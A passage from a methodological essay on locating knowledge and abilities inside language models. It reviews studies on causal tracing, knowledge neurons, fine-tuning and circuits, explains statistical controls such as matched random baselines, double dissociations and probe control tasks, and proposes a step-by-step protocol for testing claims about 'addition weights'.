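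They consider where a model carries information a separate question from where to intervene to change its answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average. Tracing may therefore help choose the token, even though it doesn't help choose the layer for a particular fact. Their results cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Because the results concern whole layers, they don't rule out a closer match between tracing and editing for smaller units.

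The results are a bigger problem for the reverse inference, that a fact is stored wherever an edit succeeds. If edits work almost everywhere, success at the chosen layer is little evidence that the fact was there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* makes this point with a method that searches for the best possible edit at a given location. It reports a case where the evidence from editing looks strong but the localization clearly fails.

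### Single facts and whole datasets

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that single facts have no location, but the abilities a dataset requires do. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) also suggest in *Knowledge Localization* that the assumption that a few neurons hold a fact may be too rigid.

Huang and colleagues' "fidelity" test checks whether a method finds the same place when a fact is reworded. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword each one four times, and compared the locations each method found in GPT-J. The average overlap between wordings was 37.3% for knowledge neurons, 32.7% for the top three layers in causal tracing, and 7.2% for circuits.

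They consider these figures too low for a real location, but it is more useful to compare them with chance. The knowledge-neuron method selected about 15 of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons per prompt, so two random selections would almost never share one. Two random selections of three layers out of 28 would overlap by about 11%. The reported overlaps are higher, so both methods found something stable across wordings. It might not be the fact itself, since some neurons could score highly on every prompt. Measuring the overlap between different facts would show whether they do. The low overlap also fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that different question formats depend on different units.

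The "reliability" test repeats each method's check with a control. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4% of prompts, while zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the percentages count a tiny drop the same as a large one. Editing layers other than the one ROME had picked worked about as well, which is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found. The circuits on their own gave the right answer only 12.3% of the time.

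To find the neurons for an ability, Huang and colleagues average integrated-gradients scores over a whole dataset and keep the neurons with the most extreme scores, about 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. For Llama-2-7B, the neurons found on two halves of GSM8K overlapped by 96.4%. As with MathNeuro, this overlap could come from the format and digits that all the problems share rather than from maths.

Removing the neurons doesn't settle the question either. Llama-2-7B solved none of the GSM8K problems before any neurons were removed, so removing them couldn't reveal a role in maths. On a test that asks for the emotion in a text, removing the largest set of located neurons lowered accuracy from 17.6% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 17.4%. The located neurons clearly matter for the test, but a model that had lost only its ability to recognise emotions would still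 guess right sometimes, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the required form.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K while letting only some neurons change. The table shows accuracy in percent after one, five and ten passes through the training data.

| Neurons trained | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the located neurons | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
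| All others, with the located neurons set to zero | 25.4 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| A random set as large as the located one | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

Training the located neurons works much better than training random ones, but the model does equally well without the located neurons, so they are not necessary for solving these problems, at least once the rest of the model has adapted. With larger sets, even the random neurons reached 24.3% after five passes, so part of the located neurons' advantage is faster learning.

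The jump from zero to about 25% after a single pass suggests that the model already had much of the ability and mainly had to learn how to present its answers. Training the GSM8K neurons also raised accuracy by 22 points on MetaMath, another set of maths problems, with little effect on the other datasets. MetaMath consists partly of reworded GSM8K problems, so this gain could come from their shared format and vocabulary rather than a general maths ability. Maths problems with a different layout and form of answer would be a better test.

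### What fine-tuning changes

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on a task and see which weights change most. This shows where training acted, which may not be where the original model did the task. In plain gradient descent, one step changes the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by

$$\Delta W_{ij} = -\eta \sum_t g_{i,t}\, x_{j,t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x_{j,t}$ is the input at token $t$, and $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. A weight moves a lot if its input is very active and changing its output would reduce the loss. The invented digit neuron D had no part in adding before fine-tuning, but it is active throughout any set of sums. Fine-tuning on sums could therefore change its outgoing weights considerably, and might give it a part in adding.

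How far a weight moves also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size. On the first step, a weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves almost exactly as far as one with a gradient of 1. Ranking weights by how far they moved can therefore give different results under Adam than under plain gradient descent, even on the same data. This may be one reason the weights that had changed most made poor grafts in Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments.

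Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning changes an ability a model already has. They trained small transformers to count letters in artificial texts. In one experiment, nearly all the counting examples were for the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using texts in which *b* always appeared one more time than *a*.

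The model learned to give the right number for b, but only on texts with this pattern. It was apparently still counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a again and lowered its accuracy on b. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

Those neurons adjust the result of a different count, which gives the right answer as long as the pattern holds. Someone could easily conclude that they count b, because they would pass a test of necessity for counting b and removing them doesn't harm the original task. Testing the model on texts with unrelated numbers of a and b reveals the mistake.

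Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying ability more, and the pattern in the training data was an unusually easy shortcut. But Jain and colleagues found similar signs in more realistic models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one version, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% within 30 training steps, compared with a rise from 12% to 31% in a control model that had never learned to write twists. After 3,000 steps, the control reached 81% and the fine-tuned model 75%, so the evidence that the ability had survived is how quickly it came back.

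## Controls that separate a role from a coincidence

Jain and colleagues could interpret the quick return of plot twists only because they had also trained a model that had never learned to write them. Claims about weights need similar comparisons. If removing some weights lowers accuracy on sums by 27 points, we still need to know what happens when we remove other weights, test other tasks, use new data, and repeat the experiment on an untrained model.

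### Random sets that resemble the chosen one

A baseline of random sets is too easy to beat, as MathNeuro's was, unless the sets match the chosen one in number, layer, weight size and activity. Layer matters because some layers are more sensitive than others.

Suppose a researcher has chosen 30 neurons. For each one, they list the 50 neurons in the same layer that are most similar in the size of their outgoing weights and in their average activity on sums, and draw one at random. The 30 draws make up one matched set. They build 1,000 such sets, remove each in turn, and count the number $r$ that do at least as much harm as the chosen set:

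$$p = \frac{r+1}{1{,}001}$$

If 4 of the 1,000 sets do at least as much harm, $p$ is 5/1,001, or 0.005. The formula adds 1 because, if the chosen neurons are no different from random ones, their set is one more draw and could take any of the 1,001 ranks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same calculation for comparing a trained model with randomised ones, and notes that it is valid for any number of draws. With 20 draws the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small test can be worth running. A single draw is not enough, as CRANE's random baselines showed.

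A researcher can also match control neurons to the chosen ones on a particular confound, such as how strongly they respond to digits in dates. If disabling the controls harms sums as much as disabling the chosen neurons does, the chosen neurons may have only their response to digits in common.

Sometimes good matches don't exist. If the 30 neurons are the most active in their layer, every random set will be less active, and the comparison will favour the chosen set. The researcher should therefore report the average weight size and activity of both sets.

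Researchers also have to decide whether a random set may overlap with the chosen one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested both options on four published circuits in small trained models. Removing each circuit did more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this still held for every circuit except the one for completing the documentation of Python functions.

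A matched baseline doesn't test specificity. The invented neuron G, which every task needs, would easily pass.

### Two sets and two tasks

To test whether a set of weights is specific to one task, researchers usually remove it and check performance on other tasks. A larger drop on one task doesn't establish specificity, because that task may just be more fragile. Suppose a sum takes ten steps, a translation question takes one, and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. It then gets 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of sums right, and 99% of translation questions. If removing the weights lowers accuracy to 93% per step, accuracy falls to 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, on sums and to 93% on translation. Sums drop 42 points and translation drops 6, although the damage to each step is the same.

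Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, meaning two patients with opposite patterns of loss. To do the same with a language model, the researcher needs a second set of weights, chosen for the other task. The table shows invented losses in percentage points.

| Removed set | Loss on sums | Loss on translation |
|---|---|---|
| A, chosen for sums | 42 | 6 |
| B, chosen for translation | 5 | 30 |

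Suppose both tasks depended on a single resource, and more damage to it always lowered both scores more. Set A harms sums more than set B does, so it must have damaged the resource more and should also harm translation more. It harms translation less, so a single shared resource can't explain the table. This argument compares numbers only within each column, so it holds even if a point on sums isn't equivalent to a point on translation.

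Bair and colleagues' result for the smallest Llama model fills only half of such a table. Removing the heads found with GSM8K harmed GSM8K much more than short sums, but GSM8K may be more fragile. To fill the other half, removing the heads found with short sums would have to harm short sums more, and GSM8K less, than removing the GSM8K heads does. Armstrong and colleagues' results on neurons for three languages and code come closer to a full double dissociation, because removing each set mainly harmed its own category.

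A double dissociation shows that two sets of weights have different roles, but not what those roles are. The table would look the same if set A's role were reading digits and set B's were writing French words. A second task more similar to the first rules out more of these other roles, but it must not be a step in the first. For example, adding requires finding the numbers in the prompt, so removing the weights that find numbers would ruin both tasks. No double dissociation could appear, even if other weights were used only for adding. Deciding which of two numbers is larger is a better second task because it isn't a step in adding them.

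The argument also assumes that more damage never improves performance, which isn't always true of language models. Noise alone can produce a double dissociation if the researcher chooses each set of weights because it did the most harm to its own task, then tests it on the same examples.

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call it "double dipping" when researchers use the same data to select something and then to measure it. Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, reported that the team found at least one case in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals.

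Suppose a researcher tests each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for a role in a certain task, using a 5% significance level. Even if none of the heads matters, about 51 will appear significant by chance.

Some of these will even seem to have large effects. Suppose the model gets half the answers right and each removal gives an independent score on 100 items. The standard deviation of a score is then

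$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. The most extreme of 1,024 such scores in one direction lies about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, so the worst-looking head will appear to cost about 16 points, although it does nothing.

In practice, researchers test every head on the same items, and removing an inert head leaves most answers unchanged, so the scores vary less. But suppose each removal has a 2% chance of changing any given item from right to wrong, and the same chance of changing it from wrong to right. The removal that looks most harmful will still appear to lower the score by about 7 points.

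One response is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads, each would need a $p$ below 0.00005. With 1,000 random sets, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.001, so no head could pass, however important. The researcher would need more than 20,000 random sets for any head to pass.

Usually it's easier to choose the heads on one dataset and measure their effect on another. Removing the inert head, which seemed to lower the score by 16 points, will lower it by about zero on average in the new data. The researcher can also test the selected heads together, which takes one test instead of 1,024. The same rule applies to every setting, including how many heads to remove and what to replace them with. Christ and colleagues broke this rule when they chose the best of eight values of K for MathNeuro.

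A simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows that the bias can spread to comparisons that weren't used for the selection. The simulated brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The researchers picked the region by its difference between A and D, which favored points where noise happened to raise the response to A. In the same data, the region seemed to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01). This false difference disappeared when they defined the region with independent data. Someone who picks neurons because they fire more on sums than on novels could likewise find a spurious difference between sums and dates.

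Researchers can sometimes use the same data twice without error, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against a blanket rule forbidding it. Reuse distorts the result only if the selection and the measurement depend on the same noise. Suppose a researcher picks neurons by their activity on 100 sums, then removes them and measures accuracy on those sums. If the neurons are inert, their activity should have little to do with which answers happen to change, so the measured loss of accuracy is close to unbiased. Picking the neurons by that loss would be circular.

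Testing on new data doesn't rule out a confound that the new data shares with the old. Two halves of GSM8K, for example, share the same layout and answer format. The second dataset should therefore differ from the first in both.

### Untrained models and shuffled answers

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the number of tests, so it reported regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a finding a "dead salmon" if the same method also produces it in a system that can't contain the proposed mechanism. Cao and colleagues' fully reset BERT is one such system.

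*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two control tests for methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. One test randomises a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the last to the first, and recalculates the highlighting. A method called Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same pictures throughout, so it couldn't be showing what the network had learned. The plain gradient's pictures changed, as they should if they depend on the learned weights.

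Integrated gradients and gradient times input, which are also used to score the importance of neurons, gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the pictures still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score had about zero correlation with the original. A large input tends to give a large score whatever the gradient is. Researchers who rank neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient may therefore end up with a list of active neurons.

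For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. This test also suits arithmetic. One small model is trained on real sums and another on sums with shuffled answers. Both get the same digits, operator signs and layout, but the second has no addition to learn. If a method finds equally convincing "addition weights" in both models, it is probably detecting the format, or weights that memorise answers.

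How much of the model to randomise depends on the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 fully randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the word vectors and survives random layers.

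Another experiment kept the word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. In a small model from the Pythia family, the word vectors of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. That difference is what training the layers contributed, and it is much smaller than the gap between a probe's score and guessing.

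Comparison with a randomised model is a weak control, because any effect of training can be enough to produce a difference. For ablation, a more useful control is to run the same search on arbitrary groups of prompts, such as the Monday and Tuesday questions.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe with enough capacity can also learn a task by itself. For example, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun even if the model's activations contain nothing about nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by assigning each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. They train the same kind of probe on these random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity, which here describes a probe rather than a neuron.

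On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a simple linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real and random labels was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

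The method assumes that success on random labels can only come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own probe scored 74% on them. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Activations that clearly identify each word also make random labels easier to learn, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe.

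Random labels would also miss a problem that is peculiar to addition. Suppose the model's activations $h$ encode the two numbers in a sum so that $a = u \cdot h$ and $b = v \cdot h$. A linear probe can then find the answer even if the model never adds:

$$a + b = (u+v)\cdot h$$

The probe does the adding itself, and this wouldn't help it predict random answers, so it would pass Hewitt and Liang's test. A better control is to train the same probe to predict a quantity the model has no reason to calculate, such as $a + 3b$. If it predicts this equally well, its success with $a + b$ is no evidence that the model has added the numbers.

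For other confounds, researchers can shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a model's written reasoning and copies them into a run in which the model answers directly. This sometimes corrects the answer, more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe that seems to predict which activations will work might only detect their position. As a control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves only the effect of position. The real probe beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

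The same approach works for digits. The researcher shuffles the "calculation" and "no calculation" labels among prompts with digits, and separately among prompts with number words. A probe that only detects digits will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the activations contain some information. The model may not use it.

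### Formal tests of circuits

Shi and colleagues also devised stricter tests, which compare a circuit with an ideal one instead of a random one. They have three parts:

- A circuit that does the whole task should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower.
- Once the researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores on the same examples.
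- Every connection should matter. To decide what counts as mattering, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its connections and measure the change. A real connection should make a larger difference than most of these irrelevant ones.

The table shows the results for the four circuits in trained models.

| Task | Performs like the model | Nothing left after removal | No surplus connections |
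|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completing Python documentation | No | No | Conflicting results |
| Choosing the right name | No | No | No |
| Choosing a later year | No | No | No |

The circuits outscored the full model on only 3% to 24% of examples. The researchers could remove about half of the connections from the circuit for choosing a later year, and about 20% from the one for choosing a name, with little effect on how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour.

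A circuit can fail a strict test without being a coincidence. Of these circuits, the ones for names and years still reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections.

Passing a test can also be weak evidence. The circuit for repeated sequences passed the second test because the researchers found no statistical relation, but they had only 40 sequences and didn't measure how often the test misses a real relation. The amount of damage was misleading in another way. For names and years, replacing the signals on every connection with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the signals in the circuit. Perhaps a mixture of signals from two prompts disrupts later layers more than a consistent set from the wrong prompt. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros instead.

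Some ambiguities remain even with perfect measurements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny model in which units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping either unit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so there are two equally small explanations of it.

Switching a unit on shows whether it has a role. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if only B affected the output. The same test on B shows that B has a role too. In a large model, it is harder to know which units to switch on because a backup may work only in certain contexts.

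### Models whose answer is known

A method for finding the weights behind an ability is easier to trust if it finds the right ones in a model where researchers already know which they are. Shi and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program determines which connections produce the output. One of their two programs reversed a sequence, and the other calculated the proportion of tokens that were "x".

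Both compiled circuits passed the tests. This is reassuring about the tests of what remains after removal and of surplus connections, but the circuits were guaranteed to pass the first test because each performs identically to its model by design. Compiled models are also unusually tidy, so a method could succeed on them and still fail on a trained model with superposition and backup components.

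A method called gradient routing produces a more realistic test. Researchers reserve some weights for one kind of text before training. A mask $m(x)$ then determines which weights each text $x$ may change:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, m(x) \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

For texts with sums, the mask is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others, so training on these texts can change only the reserved weights. Some later variants also set the reserved weights to zero while the model trains on other texts, so that the rest of the model doesn't come to depend on those weights.

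After training, the researchers delete the reserved weights to check that the model can no longer add. They can then give the intact model to someone who doesn't know which weights they reserved and who uses an attribution method to look for them. Suppose they reserved 10,000 of the model's 10 million weights, and the method returns 10,000 candidates, of which 6,000 are correct. A random list of the same length would contain about 10 correct weights.

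But this shows only that the method can find whatever the reserved weights learned from sums. Because routing sorts whole texts rather than abilities, if digits appear mainly in sums, those weights will learn to read digits as well as to add, and a method that finds only the weights for reading digits will get a high score. Researchers can reduce this problem by including many dates, prices and number-copying exercises among the other texts. Routing also makes the ability more localised than it may be in an ordinary model, so a method that does well here could still report a neat set of weights in an ordinary model that has none.

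### A protocol for "addition weights"

Suppose a researcher claims that the outgoing weights of 30 neurons in one layer are a model's addition weights. This means that the model needs them to add, and that they compute the sum rather than encode the input numbers or output the answer. The following steps test this claim in order.

1. **Check the selection method.** Run it on a model with reserved weights for addition, and on a small model trained on sums with shuffled answers. If it misses the reserved weights, or gives equally convincing results with shuffled answers, being on its list is no evidence that a weight adds. The claim then has to rest entirely on the later steps.

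2. **Measure the loss on new data.** Choose the neurons and every setting on one dataset. Write down the smallest loss that would count, say 20 points, before removing the neurons on a second dataset with new numbers and a different layout. A smaller loss refutes the claim that the model needs these weights. They may have backups, but a claim about a larger set needs fresh test data.

3. **Compare the loss with 1,000 matched random sets.** If 50 or more do at least as much harm, $p$ is above 0.05 and the neurons are not clearly special.

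4. **Change the replacement.** Instead of zero, use each neuron's average over ordinary text. If the loss disappears, the zeros probably caused it, and the sums didn't need the information these neurons carry.

5. **Test matched inputs.** Include questions that require finding a number in the prompt, and multiplications with the same results as the sums. An equal loss on the number-finding questions suggests that the neurons read or fetch numbers. An equal loss on the multiplications suggests that they write the answer. Either result counts against the claim. If sums in digits suffer but sums in words don't, the claim holds at most for written digits.

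6. **Look for a double dissociation.** Find a second set of neurons for deciding which of two numbers is larger, and test both sets on both tasks with new data. The claim that the first set is specific to addition fails this test if removing it harms comparisons at least as much as removing the second set does. It also fails if the second set does at least as much harm to sums as the first.

7. **Find out whether the answer is already there.** Train one probe to predict $a + b$ from the activations just before the layer, and another to predict $a + 3b$. If the first does clearly better, earlier weights have probably already added the numbers. The 30 neurons may then only pass the answer on, and calling their weights "addition weights" would be wrong even if the model can't add without them.
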